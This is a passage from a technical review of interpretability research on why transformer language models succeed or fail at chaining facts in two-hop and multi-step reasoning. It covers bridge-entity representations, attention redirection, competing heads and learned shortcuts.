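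*DiscoLoop* is better evidence for the importance of form, because its looped model fell well short until the researchers adjusted the vectors at the bridge. The two results may differ because the studies used different test questions. *DiscoLoop* drew its hardest questions from a separate network of 5,000 facts. In the study by Kohli and colleagues, the unpractised facts were only 5% of a single network, so most of their entities also appeared in many practised facts. This probably made it easier for the model to learn one form for each entity.

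### The identity bridge

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* used a patching test to isolate the mismatch of form. The researchers took the vector that a GPT-2 model forms when it works out the bridge entity from the first fact, and inserted it where the bridge's name would stand in a question about the second fact alone. For combinations the model had not practised, it never gave the right answer. The researchers then tried perhaps the simplest remedy, which is to train the model to repeat the name of each bridge entity.

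Models trained only on single facts could answer two-hop questions once their training also included examples in which a bridge entity was both the input and the correct output. When only some of the bridge entities had such examples, accuracy closely followed the proportion that did.

The remedy may not produce a second lookup, however. The researchers explain it with a model so simple that it has no steps. It assigns each input token a row of scores, one for every possible output, and adds up the rows. For a two-hop question with starting entity *a* and relations *r*₁ and *r*₂, the score of the answer *c* is

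*W*(*a*, *c*) + *W*(*r*₁, *c*) + *W*(*r*₂, *c*).

This model can't find the bridge first and then use it, so it can answer correctly only if the row for *a* already favours *c*, as though "Imagine" were directly associated with Yoko Ono. The repetition examples create such an association by making the bridge's row favour both the bridge itself and *c*. The row for *a* must also favour the bridge, and training tends to find the simplest table that fits the data, which reuses the bridge's whole pattern for *a*, including *c*. For one first relation and many entities, the paper proves that the right answer outscores every other answer with the repetitions but not without them.

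Such a shortcut should fail when one starting entity leads to several answers. A song's performer and producer, for example, have different spouses. The row for "performer" adds the same amount to "Yoko Ono" whatever the song is, so it can't select the performer's spouse from those associated with this song. GPT-2's accuracy fell along with the simple model's as the number of first relations rose from one to nine, and models in the style of Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma also declined.

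Penalising large weights more strongly recovered much of the lost performance. In those runs, the vector formed from the first fact moved towards the vector for the bridge entity's name, as real two-step reasoning would require. The model may therefore learn a shortcut from repetition alone, but adding the stronger penalty seems to produce something closer to two lookups.

The paper also looks for shortcuts in pretrained language models. After fine-tuning on single facts, the models gave the correct two-hop answer a higher probability even when the prompt left out the first relation, for example by asking in which city a novel "was born". The increase was larger for questions that the models went on to answer correctly. This suggests a direct link from the novel to the city, but the result would also fit a two-step route. A capable model could interpret the prompt as referring to the novel's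 author, find the author, and look up the birthplace.

### Why invented facts fail when real ones often work

The experiments on artificial networks help explain conflicting evidence from language models. Models hardly ever combine invented facts that they learned separately, while the best models of 2024 could combine real facts about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country.

When Balesni and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on invented facts, the models gave the correct two-hop answers about as little probability as they gave randomly shuffled answers, and this didn't improve during training. Training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, so that the model could look them up in order, made almost no difference.

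Another experiment tried to shape the bridge's vector directly, using an extra training signal that rewarded the model when the vector at the end of the description, after layer 10, either predicted the bridge's name or resembled its input vector. The model learned to produce such vectors for the couples in its two-hop training questions but not for the other couples, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the intended form would have helped with those.

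Questions about the held-out couples combine two unpractised facts, which was the hardest case for the artificial models too. The training set also had only one distinct two-hop question for every two facts, the same ratio of 0.5 as in 2WikiMultiHopQA. Given the results of the artificial experiments, complete failure is expected.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* found the same dependence on practice in models trained from scratch on English biographies. Each synthetic person had a friend, an enemy and six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer. For one group of people, the pretraining text also included combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The paper tested nine versions of this added text.

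In the most successful version, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people from this group who had not appeared in fine-tuning. For the group without combined facts, accuracy was 1% or 2% in every version. Forgetting explains little of this low accuracy, because the model in the most successful version still correctly answered 82% of one-hop questions about that group.

The model may have reached 76% without chaining any facts, though. A sentence that gives the birthday of Zinedine's friend without naming the friend states the two-hop answer, which the model can memorise. Accuracy was only 2% when the training text always named the friend. The paper concludes that the models probably learned associations for particular people instead of a general method, and accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1% or 2%. The study is better evidence that models fail to chain unpractised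 facts than that practice teaches them to reason.

Pretraining gives a model a great deal of practice at using real facts. The text describes famous people and countries indirectly in many ways, so the model often has to use a fact about Lennon when the text describes him without naming him. This would train the later layers to start lookups from internal vectors, and possibly to store their own copies of the facts. It would also explain why Llama 3 8B correctly answered roughly 20% of two-hop questions in Balesni and colleagues' tests when the first fact was invented and the second was real. Those tests used 17 small sets of invented facts and 63 kinds of question. The model knew over 99% of the first facts and about 65% of the second, so if errors on the two were independent, it combined slightly under a third of the pairs it knew.

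Balesni and colleagues describe this as success when either fact is real, but in all 17 sets the invented fact came first. Reversing the order would be a good test of whether practice in the second position is what matters. A model would have to identify Lennon from "the performer of Imagine" and then recall an invented fact about him, such as his favourite programming language. If the explanation is right, the model should do much worse than with the original order.

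Facts that appear together are also easier to combine. When Balesni and colleagues put both invented facts in the same training document, or in the prompt along with ten unrelated pairs, Llama's accuracy rose above zero. In a shared document, the first person's name can become directly associated with the final city, so the model doesn't need a second lookup. In a prompt, the heads can read both facts without recalling anything from the weights. Many related real facts also share documents, so success on real questions partly overstates how well models chain facts. Shared documents probably don't explain all of that success, because the test behind the 80% figure was designed to exclude such cases.

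A mismatch of form explains the evidence on real facts less well. Pretrained models can already repeat names, which is the skill that the identity bridge adds. Balesni and colleagues also used names that were single tokens in Llama's existing vocabulary, yet their models still failed. The errors that back-patching corrects also suggest that lower layers can often use the internal form of a real entity. However, Shi's standard vectors for the bridge entity greatly raised Qwen's accuracy, so the original vector was evidently unsuitable or incomplete in those questions.

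Nobody has measured how much second-hop practice a typical real fact receives in pretraining, so the explanation from practice remains hard to test on large models. It also doesn't explain why models fail on so many pairs of well-known facts. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026), which studied a different kind of inference, may offer a clue. It found that some facts a model can recall are "inert", meaning that the model doesn't draw further conclusions from them. Whether a fact was inert depended less on whether the model could recall it than on whether a simple linear method could read the relation from the model's vectors before fine-tuning. If the same holds for two-hop questions, answering both single questions correctly doesn't show that a model knows the facts in a form it can combine.

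## Attention that does not change with the question

Even when the bridge is in a usable form, later heads must read from the right positions to use it. The matrices that produce a head's queries and keys stay the same after training, but the head computes its attention weights for each prompt from the residual stream at its layer. Earlier layers change the stream when they find the bridge, so a later head can read from a position it would otherwise have ignored. Attention reconfiguration is this change in where a head reads.

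How much attention has to change with the question depends on whether the facts are in the prompt or in the model's weights. Suppose one sentence in a prompt is "John Lennon performed 'Imagine'" and another is "John Lennon married Yoko Ono." A head can find the first sentence by matching the song title. The second sentence doesn't mention the song, so a head can find it only after "John Lennon" has become part of its query. This is the query composition described earlier. When the facts are in the weights, heads need to search less because MLPs can supply the facts. This explanation therefore applies most directly to questions whose facts are in the prompt, and most of the experiments use such questions.

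### How a small transformer learns to redirect its attention

If a prompt says that A is the father of B and B is the father of C, LLaMA-2-7B correctly completes "A is the grandfather of" with C. When Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added a second, unrelated family of D, E and F in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, the model gave C and F about equal probability. The probability of the right answer fell by roughly half in all four subject areas they tried, and Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B also failed. Given the even split, the model evidently identified the end of each chain but not which chain the question was about.

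To see how this could happen, Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with three layers and one head per layer. Each prompt contained five shuffled chains of two facts (A–B and B–C) and ended with the first entity of one chain. Skipping the MLPs barely changed the accuracy, so the answers depended almost entirely on attention. The first layer always copied the first entity of each fact into the position of the second, so B's position also recorded A, and C's position also recorded B.

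For the first few hundred training steps, the other two layers attended in much the same way whatever the question was. In layer 2, the second entity of each fact attended equally to all the first entities before it. In layer 3, the final position attended equally to the second entities of all the facts. The information copied to the final position raised the score of each second entity and lowered the scores of the first entities that came before it. B is the second entity of one fact and the first entity of another, so the increase and decrease cancelled out. C is only a second entity, so its score stayed raised, as did those of the other four chain ends, and the model guessed at random among these five.

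At around 800 steps, accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In layer 2, the final position now attended to B, whose position recorded the A in the question, and copied B. In layer 3, it used B as its query and found C, whose position recorded B. This method needs *k* + 1 layers for *k* hops because it uses one layer for copying and one for each hop.

Guo and colleagues reduced this method to a model with three parameters, which makes the dependence between the layers explicit. Each attention weight has the form *e*^*u* / (*e*^*u* + *M*), where *u* is the score of the right position and *M* is the number of other positions, all with a score of 0. In the last layer, the score of the right answer is

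*u* = *γ* *w*₁ *w*₂.

Here *w*₁ is the weight with which layer 1 copies the preceding entity, *w*₂ is the weight with which layer 2 fetches the bridge, and *γ* measures how strongly the last layer matches identical entities.

Suppose *γ* is 8, *w*₁ is 1, and there are 20 other positions. If layer 2 fetches the bridge with a weight *w*₂ of 0.9, the score is 7.2 and the last layer puts about 99% of its attention on the answer. If *w*₂ is 0.2, the score is 1.6 and the share falls to about 20%. The last layer's own parameter is the same in both cases. In the second case, it reads from the wrong places because too little of the bridge has reached its query. A weak bridge signal can therefore cause attention that fails to adapt to the question.

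The three-parameter model leaves out the guessing stage. In training, its loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then dropped suddenly, which supports the view that learning to redirect attention caused the jump in the full model.

Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 1,000 prompts that each contained one distracting chain. Afterwards it usually gave the right answer even when a prompt contained four, as we would expect from a model that redirects its attention. But this evidence comes from the model's answers, not from measurements of its attention.

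Detkov and colleagues' results with decoy chains show that newer models have largely overcome this failure. These models can evidently redirect their attention to a second fact in the prompt, so a general inability to redirect attention can't explain why they fail on facts they have to recall.

### Solving a chain without redirecting attention

Some reasoning chains don't require attention to change with the question. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained a 12-layer transformer with one head per layer on two artificial tasks of one to four hops. In the number task, the last number is how many positions to step back, the number found there is the size of the next step, and so on until a step lands on a letter. In the letter task, each item is a pair of letters, and its second letter is the first letter of the next pair in the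 chain.

In the number task, the trained model passed the letter forward along the chain of numbers, rather than having the final position attend to each number in turn. At every number, the head attended the stated distance back but copied what it found only if that was a letter. The letter therefore moved one hop closer to the end of the prompt with each layer. In a four-hop example, the final position already attended to the right place in layers 1 and 2, but there was no letter there to copy until layer 3.

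Attention at the final position did not change through these layers, and the model still answered correctly. A researcher who saw the same pattern in a failed run might attribute the failure to the unchanged attention, when the cause was that the information had not arrived. In the letter task, by contrast, the head copied the matching pair whatever letters it contained, so the next layer searched with new letters.

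The study classifies heads by how their attention changes when the tokens in a prompt are reordered. A positional head keeps attending to the same positions, while a symbolic head follows the tokens to their new positions. In both tasks, accuracy reached its maximum only once the heads had become purely positional or purely symbolic. The number task required both kinds of head, while the letter task required only symbolic heads. The model learned the number task one hop at a time as more positional heads formed. It learned all lengths of the letter task at almost the same time, because they all depended on a symbolic head in the last layer.

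Urrutia and colleagues also found that both these models and ordinary language models could do the letter task on much longer sequences than they could the number task. A head can therefore attend to the wrong place just because the prompt is long, regardless of how many hops the question has.

### Comparing attention on simple and combined tasks

If a model doesn't detect that a task has two steps, its attention should look much the same on that task as on a one-step task. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, using prompts that teach two skills by example. An asterisk before a pair of words means "give the opposites", and a hash sign after the pair means "swap the words". The right response to "* Rich Humble #" is therefore "Proud Poor". Each prompt contained examples of each skill alone and a few of the two combined.

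Raising the number of single-skill examples in the prompt from 2 to 30 per skill made most of the 12 models worse at combined tasks. The average accuracy of the original 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on these tasks fell by 7.5 points. A common error was to apply only one skill. The more examples of opposites the prompt contained, the more often the model gave opposites without swapping them. The models seem to have matched the question to any example that shared a symbol with it.

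To compare attention, Liu, Xu and colleagues ran Mistral 7B on 100 simple questions and 100 combined ones, all preceded by the same examples. They recorded the attention output in layers 15, 17 and 19 and calculated the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of questions. On the task that combined opposites with swapping, where the model did badly, outputs for simple and combined questions were about as similar to each other as outputs within each group. The two groups were clearly different on the task that combined opposites with past tense, where the model did well.

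This is a correlation, and the two tasks differ in more than the model's success. Comparing correct and incorrect answers within one task would be a fairer test. The measurement also uses attention outputs, which depend on both where a head attends and the content at those positions. A head could attend to different positions that contain similar information and produce nearly the same output, or attend to the same positions and produce different outputs because the content has changed.

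The researchers looked at attention weights separately, in layers 12, 15 and 18. The question's tokens gave all three groups of examples attention of roughly the same order of magnitude. The researchers acknowledge that a model could still use each group differently while giving them similar total attention.

Experiments that changed the prompt give better evidence that the models misunderstood how the examples related to the task. Writing out the intermediate result in the combined examples raised average accuracy over the 12 models only from about 64% to 67%. Labelling every example with the steps it illustrates, and marking the missing steps with question marks, raised it to 73%. Tags that only named the kind of example also raised accuracy, but adding more examples of single skills still lowered it.

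A missing intermediate result can't explain one of the errors made with written steps. Given "* Grow Respect #", a model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect #" as its first step. It then only had to swap the two words, but it also replaced each with its opposite again and wrote "Respect Grow". The intermediate result was already in the text, but the model failed to adjust to the step that remained.

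### Changing where heads read

Interventions can show whether better attention would be enough to fix a failure. In an early example, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tested GPT-2 Medium on descriptions such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", each followed by a question about the colour of one object. The model always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

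The researchers traced the heads involved and compared them with those for the John-and-Mary task, which the same model solved every time. Of the 32 most important heads in each task, 25 were the same. In both tasks, mover heads copied the final answer. On the colour task, a few other heads carried information about the object being asked about to the end of the prompt. Blocking these heads' attention to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, while blocking the attention of random heads to the question left it at about 50%.

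The main difference was in four heads that help to rule out the wrong name in the John-and-Mary task. Three are inhibition heads, like those described earlier in GPT-2 Small. On the colour task they were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours without favouring the wrong ones. The fourth is a negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. It was mostly idle on the colour task. Merullo and colleagues then forced these heads to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours:

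| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new errors, but the researchers needed the correct answer to know which colours were wrong. The gain from the negative mover head is especially unsurprising, because the head directly lowers the scores of two known wrong answers.

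The result for the inhibition heads is more informative, because they work mainly through other heads. When the inhibition heads attended to the wrong colours, the mover heads' attention to those colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the mover heads contributed about three times as much to the right answer. The later part of the mechanism therefore worked on this task once the inhibition heads' attention was corrected. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming that components will be reused this way in other settings.

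Merullo and colleagues suspect that the inhibition heads did not attend to the wrong colours by themselves because information about the object in question was incomplete when those heads ran. The positions of the heads fit this explanation. The heads that carry the information are mainly in layers 11 and 12, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. Heads in the same layer run at the same time, so an inhibition head in layer 12 can't use what another head in that layer writes. The mover heads start around layer 15, late enough to receive all of the information. If this is right, the unhelpful attention results from information arriving too late. The researchers present this as speculation and suggest that a second pass through the same heads might help.

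Comparing copies of a model saved during training is another way to isolate the effect of attention. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues did this with Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters. They found the first copy that could complete a given prompt and the copy saved just before it, which could not. They then ran the earlier copy with the attention weights of up to 16 heads replaced by those from the later copy. This recovered most of the difference between the two copies in the probability of the right answer.

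The values that the heads copied, and the MLPs, still came from the earlier model, so these were evidently good enough and the model lacked the right attention patterns. The tasks were repeating a sequence, continuing a pattern and the John-and-Mary task, so the same may not hold for two-hop questions. The borrowed patterns also came from a model that already attended to the right positions. The earlier model may have had unsuitable query and key matrices, or it may have lacked the information those matrices act on.

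### Finding facts and combining them

When a question needs two documents out of many, a model may overlook one of them, or it may read both and fail to combine them. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, tried to separate these failures by telling the model where to look. Each prompt contained 18 documents, two of which held the facts needed to answer the question. The researchers divided the documents by position into three groups of six.

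Accuracy depended on which groups the two documents were in, and hardly at all on the distance between them. On questions based on Wikipedia, Ministral 8B answered 29.7% correctly when both documents were in the first group and 18.7% when both were in the middle. With one document in each, it scored 21.5%, closer to the lower figure. Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest link effect.

They then added a sentence naming the two documents to use. When both documents were in the last group, accuracy on the Wikipedia questions rose by 4.8 to 11.5 points, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5 7B, attention to the two documents also increased, by similar amounts across heads and mostly in the deep layers. This was measured on 100 questions that the model answered correctly with the added sentence, many of which it had got wrong without it. We don't know whether attention increased as much when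 the sentence didn't help.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the compositionality gap is often a failure to allocate attention, because models do better when an instruction names the two documents they need. Their results support a narrower claim, since the instruction also tells the model where to find the second fact, a location it would otherwise have to work out from the bridge. The gain could come from noticing an overlooked document or from skipping the step at which attention should have changed. The instruction also cuts the search from 18 documents to 2, so the researchers treat the gain as an upper limit on how much of the problem comes from failing to find the facts.

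Finding the facts was only part of the problem. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 23.3% with all 18 documents in the prompt and still scored only 40.5% with just the two relevant ones. The scoring accepted only exact matches. More lenient methods would add roughly 8 to 15 points, but many errors would remain. The models could also write more than the answer (Llama's responses averaged about 331 characters), so the test doesn't isolate latent reasoning. Overlooked documents can't explain failures when a model has to recall both facts from its weights.

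Instructions that named the wrong documents lowered accuracy on the Wikipedia questions but not on a set about fictional news events. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the questions. To answer a Wikipedia question, the model needs the first document to work out what to look for in the second. Many of the news questions need two facts that the model can look up independently, such as two dates. However, the news questions were multiple-choice, which may have made the misleading instructions less harmful. Qwen3 8B mostly withstood misleading instructions when it wrote out its reasoning, and it did as well with 18 documents as with only the relevant two.

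### Why a head reads where it does

Attention can fail to change because the bridge never reached a head, or because the head didn't respond to it. To tell which, researchers need to know what produced the head's attention scores. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) splits each score into contributions from features. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that tends to stand for something recognisable, such as the name of an aunt or uncle. The features come from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each vector from a small number of directions.

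If feature *i* has strength *aᵢ* at the position doing the reading, and feature *j* has strength *bⱼ* at the position it reads from, the score is

Σ *aᵢ* *bⱼ* (*vᵢ*ᵀ *W*_QK *vⱼ*) + remainder,

where the sum runs over all pairs of features, *vᵢ* and *vⱼ* are their directions, and *W*_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. The remainder covers constant terms and whatever the features miss. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend to that position.

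In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?". One set of heads attends from the colour word to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. The yellow and banana features raised the attention score in the first set and lowered it in the second, while the red features did the opposite. Kamath and colleagues then weakened a yellow feature and strengthened a red one, only in these heads' queries. The first set attended less to "banana", the second set attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The heads' matrices stayed the same, so the experiment directly demonstrates that changing the content of a query can redirect attention and change the answer.

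The published examples don't include a two-hop question, but the method could help diagnose a failure on one. In a failed run on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", features for Lennon might be missing at the song title, which would place the fault before the head that should retrieve them. The features might be as strong as in a successful run but add little to the head's score, which would mean that the head doesn't respond to Lennon in this form. Or the score might be normal, but another position might score higher.

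The last possibility is the hardest to examine. The method explains each position's score before softmax, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions, and researchers still have to look through those other scores by hand. Other heads can also compensate for the ones researchers alter. In one experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads because later heads began to attend where the altered ones had stopped. When they prevented this by fixing the attention of the remaining heads, they had to alter fewer than half as many.

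The evidence so far suggests that unchanged attention is sometimes a cause and sometimes a consequence. It is a consequence in the three-layer model when the bridge signal is weak, and perhaps in GPT-2 Medium's inhibition heads. It looks more like a cause in the "Shrink Disrespect" error and in Vicuna-33B, where Ni and colleagues found that other heads often attended to the right words. A head's attention can also stay the same after the head has lost its effect on a skill, so a correct attention pattern doesn't prove that the head contributes to the skill.

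Amplifying the model's own bridge signal, as in the test proposed earlier for connections between heads, would be more informative than forcing a head to read from the right place. Forcing would help whether the head had failed to respond to the bridge or never received it, so it can't settle the order of cause and effect. If amplifying the signal shifted the head's attention to the right position, its earlier attention was probably a consequence of the weak signal. If the attention stayed where it was, the fault would lie in how the head responds to the bridge.

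## Competing heads and shortcuts

A model can find the bridge, look up the second fact and still answer wrongly, because other components add more to the score of a different answer. Two results described earlier fit this account. Biran and colleagues could often decode the correct answer in failed runs, and Yu and colleagues saw late layers favour Mozart's mother over the correct answer, her husband.

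### How a working route can lose

A token's final score is roughly the sum of what all the heads and MLPs add to it. Suppose that for "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", head A adds 3 to the score of "Yoko Ono", while heads B and C each add 2 to "John Lennon". Lennon then leads by 4 to 3. If these were the only two candidates, softmax would give him a probability of *e*^4 / (*e*^4 + *e*^3), or 73%. Removing head B would put Yoko Ono ahead by 3 to 2 and give her a probability of 73% instead.

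Head A made the largest contribution all along, so a researcher who examined only that head would find nothing wrong. The reversal also depends on head A, because if it had added nothing, removing head B would still have left Lennon ahead by 2 to 0.

In a real network, heads also change what later heads read, so their effects don't simply add up. The model may need head B to answer who performed "Imagine", so the head isn't faulty in general.

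### Where long written solutions go wrong

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, looked for this kind of competition in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Phi-3. Several of these researchers had devised CREME, the weight edit described earlier. The models wrote out every step, and a "hop" is one written step, whereas most studies of two-hop questions examine a single forward pass.

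The seven kinds of problem can have any number of steps. In one, a coin starts on heads, up to 50 named people take turns either flipping it or leaving it alone, and the model writes down the coin's state after each turn. Others involve multiplying long numbers, joining the last letters of the words in a list, or tracing a short program.

Accuracy falls as the number of steps grows, even though every step needs the same skill. Qwen2.5 solved 46% of the 50-step coin problems. If errors were independent and equally likely at each step, it would get about 98.5% of single steps right, so these failures come from occasional errors on a step the model can usually do.

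Li and colleagues listed five to nine possible types of error for each kind of problem and focused on the token where a solution first goes wrong. One or two types usually accounted for most of the errors. In the 50-step coin problems, 79% of Qwen2.5's errors were wrong names, such as Alexander when it was Matthew's turn. In multiplication, 96% were wrong digits or partial results shifted by the wrong number of places. These types became much more common as problems grew longer, while the frequency of the others changed little.

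### Comparing right and wrong predictions

The researchers then compared ten correct and ten wrong predictions at the same kind of token, such as the name that opens a step in a coin problem. They distinguished two groups of heads.

Answer-writing heads, mostly in the later layers, directly raise the score of the next token. To find them, Li and colleagues calculated for each head

(*p* − *p*′) / *p*,

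where *p* is the logit lens probability of the token the model chose, taken just after the heads in that layer have added their outputs, and *p*′ is the same probability without this head's output. On the coin problems, six of Qwen2.5's ten highest-scoring heads were the same for right and wrong predictions. Even when the model chose the wrong name, the output of two such heads still favoured the right one. It ranked about fourth among all tokens on average, while the wrong name ranked between second and third.

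Processing heads influence the answer indirectly, through the answer-writing heads. The researchers found them by setting one head's output to zero at every position and measuring how far the probability of the model's original choice fell. Ten basic heads were essential to both right and wrong predictions, but the other heads that supported wrong predictions hardly overlapped with those that supported right ones. Removing any one of four "erroneous" heads raised the average probability of the correct name by about 0.6. The repaired predictions shared 14 of their top 15 processing heads with predictions that had been right from the start, so the correct route seems to have been available but outweighed by the erroneous heads.

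In the real case, unlike the sum with heads A, B and C, the competing heads act early. Three of the four are in the first layer, so they can't use information about whose turn it is, but they can change the input to many later heads.

"Erroneous" is also a misleading label, because a head that causes errors in one task can be indispensable in another. Li and colleagues list eight heads in Qwen2.5 whose removal corrects errors across several kinds of problem. Two of the eight are among the basic heads for the coin problems, where removing either one ruins right and wrong predictions alike.

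### Removing a head while the model writes

Li and colleagues turned these findings into a correction method, which works as follows:

1. Measure the model's uncertainty about each new token by its entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero when the model is certain. Intervene only if the entropy exceeds 0.3.
2. Give the text so far to a small language model, trained for this purpose, which selects three heads from a list of eight to ten.
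3. Predict the token three times, removing one of the three heads each time, and keep the majority choice.

They also tested a version that is given the exact locations of the errors and intervenes only at those tokens. The table gives average accuracy over the seven kinds of problem.

| Model | Unaltered | With correction | With correction at known errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
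| Phi-3 | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

Qwen2.5's accuracy on the coin problems rose by 12 points with the ordinary method and by 33 points when the method was given the locations of the errors. Part of the difference probably comes from the entropy threshold. Qwen2.5's wrong predictions had an average entropy of only 0.07 to 0.24, depending on the task, so the threshold must have missed many of them.

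Li and colleagues tested forbidding the model's first-choice token instead of removing a head, which might work equally well if the right token were the model's second choice. They found a marginal gain on the coin problems and large losses on multiplication and program tracing. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because when the detector flags a correct token, forbidding the first choice always changes it, whereas removing a head may not. Choosing heads with the trained selector also worked better than choosing them at random.

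The method doesn't always help. Llama 3 8B solved none of the multiplication problems, even when the correction was applied at known errors, so competition from a single head can't be the only cause of these failures.

The models wrote out their intermediate results, so a bridge that arrives late or in an unusable form can't explain these errors. Poorly directed attention could still explain them, because many of the common errors consist of copying the wrong item from the problem. A head that attends to Alexander's name instead of Matthew's will add evidence for Alexander, which then competes with the right name in the answer-writing heads. None of the seven tasks requires chaining two stored facts, so the study shows that competition can cause multi-step errors but not how often it causes two-hop ones.

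### Reaching the answer without the bridge

A model can also reach the right answer by a route that bypasses the bridge, or intermediate answer, as when Llama 3 3B gave the birth year of a film's director with no visible trace of the director. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the presence of an intermediate answer by its reciprocal rank in the logit lens (1 for the top token, 1/2 for the second and so on), taking the highest value in any layer. In 82% of correctly answered examples, this value was either at least 0.5, meaning the intermediate answer reached the top two tokens, or below 0.1, meaning it never entered the top ten. This split looks like two separate routes.

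Which route the model took was related to how it represents the words. For each task, the researchers looked for a single vector that could be added to any input's vector to give roughly the output matrix's vector for the answer. In the film task, adding this one vector would have to lead from every title to the right birth year. The better a single vector fitted a task, the less the intermediate answer tended to appear (*r*² = 0.65 across tasks). Other models gave similar results, but the relation was weaker with a different decoding method (*r*² = 0.30).

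A good fit doesn't prove that the model uses the shift. The measure also covers only the first token of each answer. The first tokens of birth years probably have similar vectors, so a shift could come close to all of them without using any information about the film.

A model may still have worked in several steps when the expected intermediate answer is absent, because it may have used different steps. To calculate (699 + 10) × 2, it could double 699 and then add 20. It could also translate a word into Spanish before finding its opposite, rather than after. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for these alternative intermediate answers too, but they acknowledge that the model may use methods they didn't consider.

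For the tasks with opposites, they tested whether the visible intermediate answer had any effect. They ran the model on a prompt that called for the German translation of one word's opposite. They then copied the vector where the intermediate answer was clearest into a prompt that called for the Spanish translation of another word's opposite. The model favoured the Spanish word for the copied opposite more than before, as expected if the vector contained that opposite. Its preference for the German word increased slightly more, so the vector must also have held information about the language or the finished answer.

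The intermediate answer seemed clearer in correct runs when the researchers pooled all the tasks, but within individual tasks it was often just as clear in incorrect runs.

These proportions may not apply to ordinary two-hop questions, which name the relations and so might encourage the model to work through them one at a time. The analysis omits the task most like the running example, getting from a song to its performer's birth year, because the model answered fewer than ten such questions correctly.

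### Shortcuts in arithmetic chains

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained small transformers that either chained the steps or bypassed them, depending on the training data. The problems were chains of one to five steps, such as *a* = 6 + 2, *b* = *a* − 3, *c* = 4 + *b*, and the model had to give the value of the last variable immediately. Results wrapped round at 23, so 23 became 0 and −1 became 22.

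When the steps always came in order, a 12-layer model solved every new problem of up to five steps, 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones. Activation patching showed that the model computed each step's result at the end of that step and passed it to the next step in higher layers. When Lin and colleagues prevented tokens from attending beyond their own step, the model could no longer solve the problems. This is good evidence that a transformer can learn to chain steps without writing them down, though this model never had to look up a variable by name, because the one it needed always came from the step before.

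Accuracy on five-step problems was only about 40% when the training data had shuffled steps. In the example above, a model can ignore the variables and add up the numbers with the signs in front of them, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, to get 9. If the second step is *b* = 3 − *a* instead, the minus sign applies to both the 6 and the 2, so the right answer is −1 (22 modulo 23), but adding the numbers as written gives 15.

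The model's errors fitted this shortcut. On five-step problems with the steps in order, the model got 92% right when no variable was subtracted, 20% when one was, and 3% to 5% when two or more were. Random guessing would give about 4%. Shuffling the steps made little difference, as expected if the model was adding the numbers, because order doesn't affect a sum.

In a larger model, changes at the variables' positions affected the output only when a variable was subtracted, which supports the same explanation. But training that model on many more problems raised its accuracy to 92% with three subtracted variables and 47% with four. It had evidently learned more than simple addition, though it still did not reason step by step reliably.

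Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in four large models from 2024. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. Its accuracy was higher than that even on nine-step problems, as long as they had no subtracted variables. Lin and colleagues examined only the models' answers, so they can't rule out that the models simply had less training on subtracting variables.

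### A shortcut that persists through further training

*Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) compares two older kinds of transformer. BERT has separate weights in each layer, while ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, much like the looped models described earlier. Each problem is a shuffled list of clauses that define each symbol as the same as the previous symbol or its reverse, and the model must work out every symbol's value.

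BERT and ALBERT both learned chains of four clauses perfectly. On chains of five or six, ALBERT still did well, but BERT did no better than guessing. BERT could learn four-clause chains with just two layers, so it can't have been resolving one clause per layer. ALBERT needed at least four layers.

Redman and colleagues then examined six-layer versions of ALBERT and BERT with one head per layer. ALBERT's tokens attended mostly to the preceding clause, as they would if the model were working through the chain in order. In BERT's later layers, tokens from every clause attended to the same token in the first clause.

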